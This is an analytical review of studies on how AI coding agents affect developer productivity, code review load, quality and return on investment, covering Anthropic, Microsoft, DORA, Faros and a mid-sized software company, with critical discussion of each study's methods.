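If a firm can review only as much code as the people who understand the system can check, those people may also be the best ones to direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to read the transcripts, rate each user's expertise and judge whether the session achieved what the user wanted.

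Expertise here means knowledge of the task. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script must apply to the accounts. A senior engineer counts as a beginner when asking a first question about an unfamiliar language.

Novices achieved "verified success", which required firm evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, in 15 per cent of sessions. Users with intermediate knowledge or better did so in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Most of the advantage came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little more. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34 per cent, compared with 29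 per cent for everyone else.

Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, subjects and estimated value, so the difference is probably not just that experts choose easier work. But the method may explain some of the difference. Anthropic treated what users asked Claude to verify as one sign of expertise and passing tests as evidence of success, so a user who asked for tests could score higher on both. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and gains if companies believe that accountants and lawyers can use it. It had no data on whether anyone later used the code.

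The results are a reason for companies to give agents to people who know the billing rules, and not only to programmers. They don't show how much time those people would save. METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down most on the tasks they knew best. Both findings can be true, because an expert may succeed with an agent more often than a novice and still work faster without one.

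## Single-company rollouts tracked through work records

Researchers with access to a single company's records can follow the same developers for years, see which code changed fastest and count what the company spent. These details can help explain how the company got its result, which an average across hundreds of firms can't do. But the companies that share such records may be unusual. Of those discussed here, one had embraced AI more eagerly than most, and Microsoft and Google sell it.

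### A target of twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened next. The unnamed company employs several hundred engineers and sells businesses an online customer-support platform. A target can backfire if developers get no time to learn the tools, but this company encouraged people to experiment and paid for commercial coding tools with no limit on seats or use. He, Agarwal and colleagues therefore regard their results as closer to an upper limit than to what an average company should expect.

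The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Usage logs from two tools, Cursor and Claude Code, show when each developer started using AI and how much they used it. The main analysis keeps the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. Of these, 451 used one of the tools and 113 had no logged use.

Early adopters were already submitting far more pull requests than other developers before they had AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own past, using a staggered difference-in-differences method. If a developer's output rises by 50 per cent after adoption, while output rises by 20 per cent among colleagues whose AI use didn't change, the estimated effect is a 25 per cent gain (1.5 divided by 1.2). Because non-users had the same target, the method also removes any effect the target had on everyone equally.

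Throughput was roughly flat in the months before adoption, which rules out that adopters were already speeding up. But the estimate of AI's effect could still be wrong if developers changed something else in the month they started using AI, such as working longer hours.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. New hires don't explain the rise, because the output of the 246 developers active in both periods grew slightly more, by a factor of 2.15.

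The 2.09 figure includes everything else that changed at the company over the year. He and colleagues' main estimate of the effect of AI is 1.46 times, or 46 per cent more pull requests. It comes from this formula:

gain = e^(0.11 + 0.025 × ln(1 + L))

L is the number of AI-written lines a developer had accumulated by the previous month. The 0.11 corresponds to a one-off jump of about 12 per cent when they start using AI, and the rest grows with use. At the levels of use in April 2026, the two parts multiply to 1.46.

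He and colleagues emphasise that the gain built up as developers used AI more, but their formula implies that most of it comes early. The first 1,000 lines are associated with 19 per cent more pull requests, and after that each doubling of the total adds less than 2 per cent. Measured by months since adoption, the average gain levelled off after the first month and was 32 per cent after three months, 27 per cent after six and 41 per cent after nine. How much developers used AI predicted their output better than how long they had used it, so a company's gains won't necessarily keep growing just because time passes.

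Most of the 46 per cent comes from the part of the formula that depends on use, and the evidence for that part is weaker. A developer who gets more done will accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output may cause heavy use as well as result from it. He and colleagues therefore call the relationship an association.

They also estimated the average effect of adoption without this term, and the answer depended a great deal on the method:

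| Method | Gain in pull requests | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after adoption, with one adjustment for the months after the target | 42% | yes |
| Compared with all colleagues in the same month | 22% | yes |
| Compared only with colleagues who had not yet adopted (Callaway–Sant'Anna) | 18% | no |
| Predicted from months without AI use (Borusyak imputation) | 14% | borderline |

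The last two methods are stricter because they don't compare developers who start using AI with those who already use it. But by early 2026 hardly anyone at the company still worked without AI, and the output of those few rose too. The strict methods therefore count much of that year's growth as growth that would have happened anyway. He and colleagues think this understates AI's effect, and there is some evidence for their view. Of the 113 supposed non-users, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written, possibly using tools that the logs did not cover.

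He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's throughput by between about 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the shared growth it caused. The lower end of that range looks high given the stricter results. A safer conclusion is that AI clearly raised the number of pull requests, probably by at least a seventh and possibly by half or more.

The study can't determine how much model improvements contributed. AI users did not gain significantly more than non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5, which came before a sharp rise in output among early Claude Code users on GitHub. But everyone at the company got access to each new model in the same month, and only 36 developers worked without AI for at least a month after the last release, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

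### Which code and which developers gained

The clearest difference was between new and old code. In repositories (stores of code, each typically holding one program or service) created since 2022, developers submitted 44 per cent more pull requests after adopting AI. In older repositories the rise was 12 per cent and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two increases was statistically significant. These figures come from the same method as the 42 per cent in the table, so a stricter method would probably lower both percentages.

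Workload fit predicts this result. The company's oldest code is a large program written in Ruby and begun in 2012, while many newer services use TypeScript, Python or Go. He and colleagues can't separate the effect of the code's age from that of the technology it uses, and they didn't measure how well the code was documented or tested. Developers may also have moved to newer projects around the time they took up AI, which would raise the count in new repositories and lower it in old ones. Even so, this company's doubling gives a bank whose main systems date from the 1990s little reason to expect the same.

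The gain also differed between heavy and light users. The quarter of adopters who used AI most submitted about three times as many pull requests as before, average users gained between 5 and 26 per cent, and light users gained nothing. But the groups reflect how much people used AI after they adopted it, and people with plenty of suitable work had more reason to use it. Light users may have spent their days on the old Ruby program. The figures therefore don't show that making light users use AI more would triple their output.

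Seniority mattered less than the early Copilot trials would suggest:

| Group | Gain after adoption |
|---|---|
| Individual contributors below senior level | 27% |
| Senior engineers | 42% |
| Staff engineers | 39% |
| Principal engineers | 38% |
| Managers | 86% |

The differences among the first four groups were not statistically significant, and there were only 16 principal engineers. Managers had the largest percentage gain, probably because many had submitted very little code before, so their extra output may be small.

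### Checks for gaming the target

A public target gives developers a reason to split their pull requests, submit trivial changes or work at weekends. He and colleagues checked for each of these.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. This is good evidence that developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pull requests, though larger pull requests don't prove that they achieved more. The number of files per pull request hardly changed, so AI may write longer code for the same job. The result is also weaker when adopters are compared with colleagues in the same month, because pull requests rose by about 15 per cent while the total number of changed lines rose by only 6 per cent, which could be chance.

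The extra pull requests weren't mainly routine work either. At April 2026 levels of use, adopters submitted an estimated 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues sorted the pull requests by their titles and branch names, but could not classify a third of them. AI tools also write more regular titles than people do, which makes their work easier to classify and may exaggerate the growth in features and fixes. More bug fixes are good news only if the bugs are old, and without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog or fixing bugs that AI had recently introduced.

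Developers worked somewhat more. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the total gain.

The timing is perhaps the best evidence that developers were not gaming the target. Counts changed little at the time of the email announcement, and each developer's output rose when that developer started using AI. If developers had responded to the email by padding their counts, everyone's should have jumped soon afterwards. Together, the checks make it unlikely that gaming explains the doubling, but they don't show that customers received twice as much, because He and colleagues had no release records either.

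### What happened to code review

The company merged far more code, and total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
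| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed at about half. But because there were so many more pull requests, the typical reviewer approved about twice as many a month without comment and still commented on only about three.

AI-labelled pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of correction, so the delay doesn't seem to come from worse code. Company-wide delays peaked in 2025 and then eased as the company sent reviewers fewer changes, so the easing doesn't show that reviewers had caught up. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that a person reviewed with comments took more than about 63 hours from first saved code to merge. That threshold peaked near 114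 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

If people check less, more faulty code should get through. He and colleagues looked for this in reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts stayed roughly flat as a share of all pull requests, falling slightly. After an AI-labelled pull request, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because the company's records didn't include outages or customer complaints. The total number of pull requests also grew a lot, so a flat share still means more reverts, and customers notice the number of failures.

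The company had AI reviewers do much of the checking, so it avoided the queue that slowed many firms in Chen and Stratton's study. Whether this was a good decision depends on how many defects the AI reviewers missed, which nobody in the study of this company measured.

### The cost of an added pull request

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months, to 44.3, so the July figure must have been about 26. The extra spending per extra pull request was:

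($856 − $42) / (44.3 − 26) ≈ $45

This assumes that the extra spending caused all of the extra pull requests, and that a pull request in April was worth the same as one in July. It covers only Claude Code. The company also paid for Cursor in July but had dropped it by April, and that saving offset part of the $814 increase. However, the figure also excludes the company's own AI agents, which arrived near the end of the period.

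The first assumption matters most. Using April's full bill of $856, the table shows what each added pull request cost if AI was responsible for more or less of that month's output.

| If AI raised throughput by | Pull requests AI added per developer | Tool cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 109%, the whole of the raw rise | 23.1 | $37 |
| 46%, the main estimate | 14.0 | $61 |
| 20%, roughly what the stricter methods suggest | 7.4 | $116 |

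None of this includes the time people spend reviewing. Half an hour from a reviewer who costs $100 an hour would add $50, more than doubling the $45.

Even $856 a month is less than 6 per cent of the cost of an engineer whose salary and overheads come to $15,000 a month, so the tool would pay for itself if it raised the value of that engineer's work by 6 per cent. But spending rose about twentyfold in nine months while output rose 1.7-fold, and tool spending per pull request went from under $2 to about $19. A company that budgets on the basis of its first few months could badly underestimate its later spending, and it may find that the last few hundred dollars per developer bring very little.

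### Two studies at Microsoft

Gains were smaller in a larger comparison based on Microsoft's records. In early 2026, the company's engineers could use two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which take typed instructions in a text window. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* estimates that engineers who started using them in the week of 5 January merged 24 per cent more pull requests over the next 16 weeks than they otherwise would have (confidence interval 14.5 to 33.7 per cent).

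The researchers estimated what adopters would have produced without the agents. They used 15 months of earlier data to learn how adopters' daily output moved with that of engineers who never used the agents, and then projected that relationship forward. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October, when there should have been no effect. They found a change of −1.1 per cent, well within the range of chance. The method could still miss something else that affected only adopters, such as a product launch in January.

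The gain was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April. The intervals around the two estimates overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance, but four months is too short to tell whether the benefit lasts. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found that the initial gain there disappeared by the third month.

GitHub Copilot had been available in Microsoft engineers' code editors for years, so the 24 per cent is the gain from adding command-line agents to existing AI tools. The gain over working with no AI could be larger. The first-week adopters were also probably keener than most.

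Output rose by 25 per cent in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and by 11 per cent in weeks when they used Claude Code. This is roughly the reverse of the GitHub records, in which releases rose among Claude Code users and hardly at all among users of Copilot's interactive agent. The three researchers, who all work for Microsoft, GitHub's owner, suggest that Copilot CLI may suit the way Microsoft's engineers work, or that people chose the tools for different jobs. Neither comparison is a good reason to buy one tool over the other.

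An older tool produced a bigger headline. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025, when most were using Copilot inside a code editor. They compared each engineer's weeks with that same engineer's other weeks, after adjusting for hours spent coding and browsing the web:

| Interactions with Copilot in the week | Share of all weeks | Pull requests compared with a week of no use |
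|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | – |
| 1 to 41 | 22.6% | +21% |
| 42 to 164 | 22.5% | +39% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +41% |

The 41 per cent figure applies only to the weeks of heaviest Copilot use. If Copilot caused all of these differences, engineers with this mix of light and heavy weeks would have produced about 23 per cent more than without it. That is much closer to the 26 per cent found in the Copilot field experiments.

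Whether Copilot did cause them is harder to say. An engineer may use Copilot most in weeks when the work is straightforward, and straightforward work also produces more pull requests. Heilman and colleagues ran seven tests of explanations like this. They found that:

- Use of Microsoft 365 Copilot in programs such as Word and Outlook hardly predicted pull requests, so a general enthusiasm for AI is not the reason.
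- An engineer's use of Copilot predicted a change of only 1 to 2 per cent in teammates' output, which makes a shared deadline an unlikely cause.
- Engineers also reviewed more code in heavy weeks, so they weren't writing more by reviewing less.
- The gain was largest, at 70 per cent, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, the opposite of what splitting would produce.

The tests are thorough, but none measures how well the week's work suited Copilot. A change to seven files can be easy if it repeats the same edit in each. An engineer who knows which tasks to give Copilot would show this pattern, but could not expect the same gain from using it on everything else.

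### How use spreads between colleagues

If light users gain nothing, a company first needs people to use the tool. The command-line study found that, among engineers who did not have Claude Code, colleagues' behaviour predicted who tried Copilot CLI much better than job level or years at the company did.

| Who was already using Copilot CLI | Odds of trying it in a given week | Odds of continuing |
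|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's direct manager | +82% | +22% |
| At least a quarter of the people who exchanged code reviews with the engineer | +54% | similar rise |

These figures are changes in odds, which make an effect sound larger than changes in probability do. If an engineer had a 2 per cent chance of trying the tool in a given week, odds 216 per cent higher would raise that chance to about 6 per cent, which is still a big difference over several months. "Continuing" means using the tool on at least five of the first 14 days.

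Engineers may copy colleagues whose work is visibly going well, or follow a hint from their manager. But engineers under the same senior manager also often do similar work, so if Copilot CLI suits that work, they may take it up at about the same time without influencing each other. The researchers compared engineers within the same week and the same broad division, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. Their advice to make use visible to colleagues is reasonable because it is easy to follow, but they haven't shown that it works.

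Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on 60 or more days in the previous three months had 83 per cent higher odds of trying the new tool than those who had not used it, but about 12 to 15 per cent lower odds of sticking with it. Those who stopped may have gone back to what they already knew. Engineers who submitted the most pull requests before the rollout were the most likely to keep using the new tool. A manager who counted only first-time users would miss both patterns and learn little about how many people would still be using the tool a month later.

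### Mixed quality in three agile teams

Measures of output other than pull requests can give different results for the same tools. In *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity*, Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues (2026) studied 21 people on three projects at a large technology consulting firm between October 2023 and November 2024. The teams worked in sprints, fixed periods of two or three weeks with an agreed list of tasks. Partway through the study, they received GitHub Copilot, an internal chatbot and a two-hour workshop.

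On one project, which builds software for a shipping business, developers completed 447 story points, up 59 per cent from 281. A story point is a team's own estimate of how much effort a task needs. Across the projects, the number of lines of code committed did not change significantly. Tomaz and colleagues conclude that AI helped developers deliver more value per line.

That conclusion is hard to accept on this evidence. Teams set their own story points, so a team that starts scoring tasks more generously will appear to speed up. The shipping developers also planned 1,155 points of work, up from 447, and the share they finished fell from 63 to 39 per cent as a result. A customer relying on the plan might well have thought delivery had got worse. There was also no comparison group, so any other change in the projects during the year could have produced the result.

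The quality results are more informative, because they come from a program that scans code for likely faults. Serious issues fell by about half on the shipping project, from 1,624 to 825, and from 313 to 261 on the second. On the third, where developers worked on legacy code and bug fixes, serious issues rose from 33 to 62 and minor issues from 28 to 103. One small team is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the weak gains in older repositories at the support-software company. Developers' opinions also fit this pattern. They liked using the tools to write tests, but fewer than a quarter were positive about help with data pipelines and connections to legacy messaging software.

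### Google DeepMind's account of its own gains

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds AI models and employs people who understand them, so it should be among the companies best placed to gain from AI. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

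The share of code changes with about 75 per cent AI involvement nevertheless rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, according to The News International.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more optimistic account the following month. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) summarises his interview with the Financial Times, in which he called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the lab's stronger position, meaning that AI systems help to build their successors, for example by designing experiments or finding bugs. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

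The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if other parts of the research have become harder or experiments have to wait for computers. The lab may also have sped up after it wrote the report. The accounts also had different purposes, since DeepMind was assessing acceleration as a safety risk, whereas a chief executive talking to a newspaper has good reason to sound confident about new products.

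The report is better evidence than the interview remark because it addresses the speed of the whole process, while the remark can't show how much faster anything became. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so even DeepMind may struggle to tell how much of its progress came from AI-written code rather than new computing power.

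## Surveys of engineering teams: which practices go with gains

Records from one company can show what happened there but not which of its habits mattered. Surveys can compare many teams. The best known comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that grew out of work begun in 2013 and has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. DORA's main claim about AI is that it amplifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones, which would help explain why similar tools bring such different results. DORA's data give reasonable support to the idea that AI helps more in well-run organisations, but much less to the idea that it makes badly run ones worse.

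### The 2025 survey

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses from June and July 2025 and more than 100 hours of qualitative data, including interviews with 78 people who develop software. DORA found respondents mainly through blog posts, emails, social media and word of mouth, and added a panel to reach under-represented groups. The sample is not random, and people who follow DORA probably care more than most about the practices it recommends. Each respondent received one of four overlapping versions of the survey, so not everyone answered every question.

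Nine in ten respondents used AI at work, but 61 per cent never used it as an agent working without direct oversight, so the results mostly describe coding assistants.

DORA scored each person's AI adoption by asking how much they relied on AI, how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve, and how much they trusted its output. It also asked about their team's releases and used the answers to score throughput and instability. Throughput combines the time from saved code to release, the frequency of releases and the time to recover from a failed one. Instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned rework.

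DORA then compared people in similar circumstances who differed in AI adoption. Those with higher adoption reported higher throughput, better code and better performance by their team, product and organisation. They also reported more instability. Burnout and friction (obstacles to a person's work) were about the same.

The differences were small, with the largest about 0.2 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that would lift someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that it was "not a huge improvement". The link with instability was the second largest of the ten DORA reported, behind the link with people's sense of their own effectiveness and larger than the link with throughput.

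A year earlier, DORA had estimated that each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption went with 1.5 per cent lower throughput and 7.2 per cent higher instability. DORA suggests that the link with throughput has since turned positive because people, teams and tools have adapted. That may be right, but DORA also changed the questions it used to measure AI adoption and the outcomes, which could explain some of the turnaround.

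DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where AI adoption was high, and instability still went with worse products and more burnout. It tested this because some managers might accept more failed releases in return for speed, especially if AI also helps teams repair them quickly.

### Testing the amplifier claim

An amplifier should produce different gains in different organisations. Researchers can test for this with a formula such as:

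outcome = a + b × AI + c × practice + d × (AI × practice)

Here b is the gain from more AI use in an organisation with an average score for some practice, such as keeping changes small, and d is how much that gain grows as the practice gets stronger. Suppose b is 0.10 and d is 0.05, with everything measured in standard deviations. The gain from AI is then 0.15 in an organisation one standard deviation above average on the practice, 0.05 at one below, and zero at two below. AI does harm only in organisations more than two standard deviations below average.

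DORA began with 15 candidate practices and found substantial evidence of this pattern for seven, which it calls the AI capabilities model:

| Practice | What AI use went with where the practice was stronger | Less welcome results |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-communicated position on AI | More individual effectiveness, better organisational performance, less friction and, with less certainty, higher throughput | – |
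| Healthy internal data | Better organisational performance | – |
| Internal data that AI tools can use | More individual effectiveness, better code | – |
| Strong version control | More individual effectiveness, better team performance | – |
| Small batches | Better product performance, less friction | Smaller gain in individual effectiveness |
| Focus on users | Better team performance | Worse team performance where the focus was weak |
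| Good internal platforms | Better organisational performance | More friction |

In most of these comparisons, AI made no clear difference where the practice was weak. The exception was teams with a weak focus on users, where higher AI adoption went with worse team performance. So "AI does little for badly run teams" would be a more accurate summary than "AI magnifies their dysfunctions".

Only one of the seven practices, a clear position on AI, has a reported effect on throughput, and none has a reported effect on the link between AI and instability. The survey is therefore weakest on how to release more software without breaking more of it, which many engineering managers would ask about first.

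Fifteen practices and ten outcomes also give up to 150 combinations, and some will look important by chance. DORA reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it, by using statistical assumptions that pull small effects towards zero.

### How the practices might work

Working in small batches means making small changes and releasing few of them at a time. AI can produce a thousand lines as easily as fifty, but the thousand take a reviewer much longer to read. Small batches also make faults easier to trace. If each change has a 2 per cent chance of causing a failure, a release containing 20 changes will fail about a third of the time, and developers must then find the change responsible. Releasing the changes one at a time lets through just as many faults on average, but the team can tell which change caused a failure and undo it without losing the other 19. Google Cloud advises that small batches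 turn speed into product performance "rather than instability". DORA's results support the claim about product performance, but the claim about instability is only plausible.

Version control software keeps every saved version of the code. A developer who saves a working version before asking an agent to edit 20 files can discard a bad attempt in seconds, and a team can restore yesterday's release if today's fails. DORA found that AI use was associated with greater individual effectiveness among people who saved often, and with better team performance among those who often undid changes. It also found that relying on these reversals does not directly reduce instability. This is unsurprising, because a release the team has to reverse counts as a failure even if customers barely notice.

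Automated tests are not among the seven practices, although the argument for them is at least as good. They can catch a faulty change before anyone reads it, and an agent can use the results to correct its own work. If faults rise from 100 to 140, tests that miss 45 per cent of them let 18 more through to reviewers or customers, while tests that miss 15 per cent let through six more. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, write that more changes lead to instability without controls such as strong automated testing. They say the survey confirms this theory, but the results for the seven practices don't test it.

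An internal platform is a set of shared tools for building, testing and releasing software. Without one, a developer may finish a feature in a day and then wait two weeks for another department to change a firewall rule. A good platform lets the developer make the change through an approved route with built-in security checks, so faster coding can lead to faster delivery. DORA found that AI use was strongly linked to organisational performance where platforms were good, but the link was negligible where they were poor. Good platforms were also linked to slightly more instability, whether or not people used AI. DORA suggests that teams take more risks when failures are easy to fix, which is a reasonable but untested explanation.

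Access to internal data gives general AI models context they otherwise lack. An assistant that can search a company's design documents might find out why the billing system rounds a certain way before it suggests a change. DORA found that this access was linked to individual effectiveness and code quality. However, two of the four questions it used to measure access asked how often respondents gave AI tools internal information or used them to retrieve it. People who find AI useful will do both more often, so the score partly measures successful AI use itself.

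Clear rules about AI should help because developers who are unsure what is allowed may avoid tools that their employer would let them use, or paste in data that they shouldn't. One interviewee held back because nobody on the team talked about AI and it was unclear whether managers would approve. DORA says its measure captures how clear an organisation's position is, whatever that position is. But two of the four questions ask whether developers feel expected to use AI and whether the organisation supports experiments with it, so a company with a clear ban would score badly on both. The results are therefore better evidence that encouraging AI use helps than that clarity alone does.

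DORA also tested value stream management, in which a team maps every step from idea to customer and looks for the slowest. AI use was more strongly linked to organisational performance where teams did this. The theory of bottlenecks predicts this, because a team that finds its changes are waiting for review can use AI to speed up review instead of generating more code that will also have to wait.

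In the report's foreword, Gene Kim gives an example from Adidas. Teams that could release software independently and got quick feedback saw productivity gains of 20 to 30 per cent, while teams closely tied to the company's central business-management software saw little or no benefit. This fits the amplifier claim, but team organisation may not be the whole explanation, because AI may also work less well on code connected to such systems.

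### Figures that people wrongly attribute to DORA

A July 2025 analysis by Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics, covered records from more than 10,000 developers. It found that developers with AI completed 21 per cent more tasks and merged 98 per cent more pull requests, while organisational delivery stayed flat. Some accounts wrongly attribute these findings to DORA's 2025 report, which found higher throughput. The mix-up may have begun with Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which presents the Faros figures alongside DORA's findings.

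Faros has since published figures for 22,000 developers:

| Change that Faros links to AI | 2025 data | 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +33.7% |
| Epics (complete features or projects) per developer | not measured | +66.2% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% |
| Size of pull requests | +154% | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
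| Production incidents per pull request | not measured | +242.7% |

The columns don't show how the same companies changed, because the two datasets differ in composition. Faros acknowledges this but still describes several of the changes as a worsening trend. The 2026 figures are also hard to reconcile. If pull requests rose by 16 per cent and incidents per pull request by 243 per cent, incidents per developer roughly quadrupled, yet bugs rose by only half. And the 66 per cent rise in epics is far above Chen and Stratton's estimate of 14 per cent more resolved issues at firms that adopted agents. Faros may be studying heavier users, or measuring something else.

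More important for the amplifier claim, Faros found no evidence, in records from more than 4,000 teams, that organisations with strong engineering before AI escaped the decline in quality that came with heavy use. Faros attributes its disagreement with DORA to the difference between surveys, which record what people feel, and telemetry, which records what their systems do. The conflict is smaller than that suggests, because DORA found that good practices go with larger benefits from AI but reported no test of whether they prevent instability. Both could be right, in which case a well-run company would gain more from AI and still have more outages.

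Faros sells software that finds such problems, so it benefits when engineering leaders worry about them. But its finding is a useful warning to companies that expect a good platform to ensure quality.

### DORA's 2026 report on return on investment

DORA does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of its annual survey. In July 2026, its website listed a guide to financial returns as its latest report, and the conference talk *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) still used the 2025 research.

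The guide, DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), includes a calculator for the first-year return. Its example company has 500 technical staff, each costing $176,000 a year:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI licences and usage, at $330 per person | $0.17 million |
| Training, at $9,600 per person | $4.80 million |
| Infrastructure | $0.10 million |
| Early fall in productivity, 15% for three months | $3.30 million |
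| **Total investment** | **$8.37 million** |
| Staff time saved | about $11 million |
| Revenue from six extra features | about $1 million |
| Extra downtime | −$0.34 million |
| **Total value** | **about $11.6 million** |

The return is the value minus the investment, divided by the investment, which comes to 39 per cent. DORA calls the calculation a "high-uncertainty estimate", and it has included some costs that a sales pitch might omit, such as the extra downtime. But nearly all the value comes from one assumption. An $11 million saving means that AI frees about 12.5 per cent of everyone's time, after deducting any time spent on the problems it causes. Changing only that number gives very different answers:

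| Net time saved | First-year return |
|---|---|
| 5% | −40% |
| 8.8% | 0% |
| 12.5% | 39% |
| 20% | 118% |

DORA cites research that found gains of 35 to 40 per cent on simple new code, but often 10 per cent or less on complex legacy code. A company that mostly maintains old systems would therefore roughly break even at best.

DORA values the saved time as the cost of hiring that the company can avoid, so the company saves the $11 million in cash only if it would otherwise have hired about 62 more people. If it had no such plans, the benefit has to come from what staff do with the time. The calculator also counts extra features as a benefit, although DORA warns against counting the same hour twice.

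DORA's example allows $330 a year per developer for tools, which looks too low for heavy users of agents. The customer-support company that doubled its pull requests was paying $856 per developer a month for Claude Code by April 2026, more than 30 times that rate. Entering a full year of that spending in the calculator, with nothing else changed, turns the 39 per cent return into a loss of about 13 per cent. Heavier use might save more time, and $9,600 seems a lot to spend on training each person, so the result could be too high or too low. A company should enter its own figures before showing the result to a finance director.

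#### The early dip

The 15 per cent fall in productivity is also an assumption. DORA attributes the fall to the time developers need to learn the tools, check AI-written code and adapt their testing and approvals to a larger volume of changes. It bases the shape of the dip on other changes in engineering practice, presents no measurement of a dip caused by AI, and says the depth and length are unpredictable. But the assumption has started to circulate as a finding. According to the summary of the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report "describes" a dip across the first one to three months.

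Work records offer little support for the idea that output dips at first and recovers with practice. At the customer-support company, developers' output rose in the first month after adoption, and Microsoft's engineers merged 29 per cent more pull requests in the second month of their rollout. METR's first trial found a slowdown, but no clear recovery with practice. Counts of pull requests could still miss a dip in finished features, or the time colleagues spend on training and review.

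Including a dip makes the forecast more cautious, since the example's return would be 130 per cent without it. But it also lets a manager with disappointing results say later that those results are following the expected curve. Unlike the productivity J-curve, DORA's dip is a real loss of output, which a company can measure. The company should decide in advance how long a loss it will accept.

### Smaller savings and slower reviews

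Developers' own estimates of the time AI saves them seem to have dropped. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year. Only 28 per cent reported noticeably less friction than before AI.

The drop in the share of developers saving more than ten hours doesn't show that AI became less than half as useful. The two years are comparable only if Atlassian asked similar developers the same question in both, which hasn't been established. A threshold can also make a modest change look large. If many developers said 11 hours in 2025 and nine in 2026, the share above ten would fall sharply even though the typical saving had fallen by only two hours. Developers may also have started comparing today's tools with last year's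 instead of with having no AI.

The earlier figure was probably too high anyway. Ten hours is a quarter of a normal working week, and if two-thirds of developers had been saving that much, companies should have seen the gain in their delivery records. Engineering leaders in the 2026 survey also reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output, so some of the time developers save may become work for more senior people.

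JetBrains, which sells programming tools, found more direct complaints about review in its October survey of the automated systems that build, test and release code. Teams using AI said that the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026). Pogorelec gives no percentage for this complaint, so we can't tell how common the problem is. Other concerns included unpredictable costs, tracking which changes AI had made, and debugging faults that it introduced.

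Nearly half of the organisations (48.8 per cent) used AI for at least one task related to these systems, such as reviewing code or diagnosing a failed build, but only 8 per cent ran AI steps directly within a build or test. So the organisations that used AI for the later stages mostly used it to help people rather than to run those stages.

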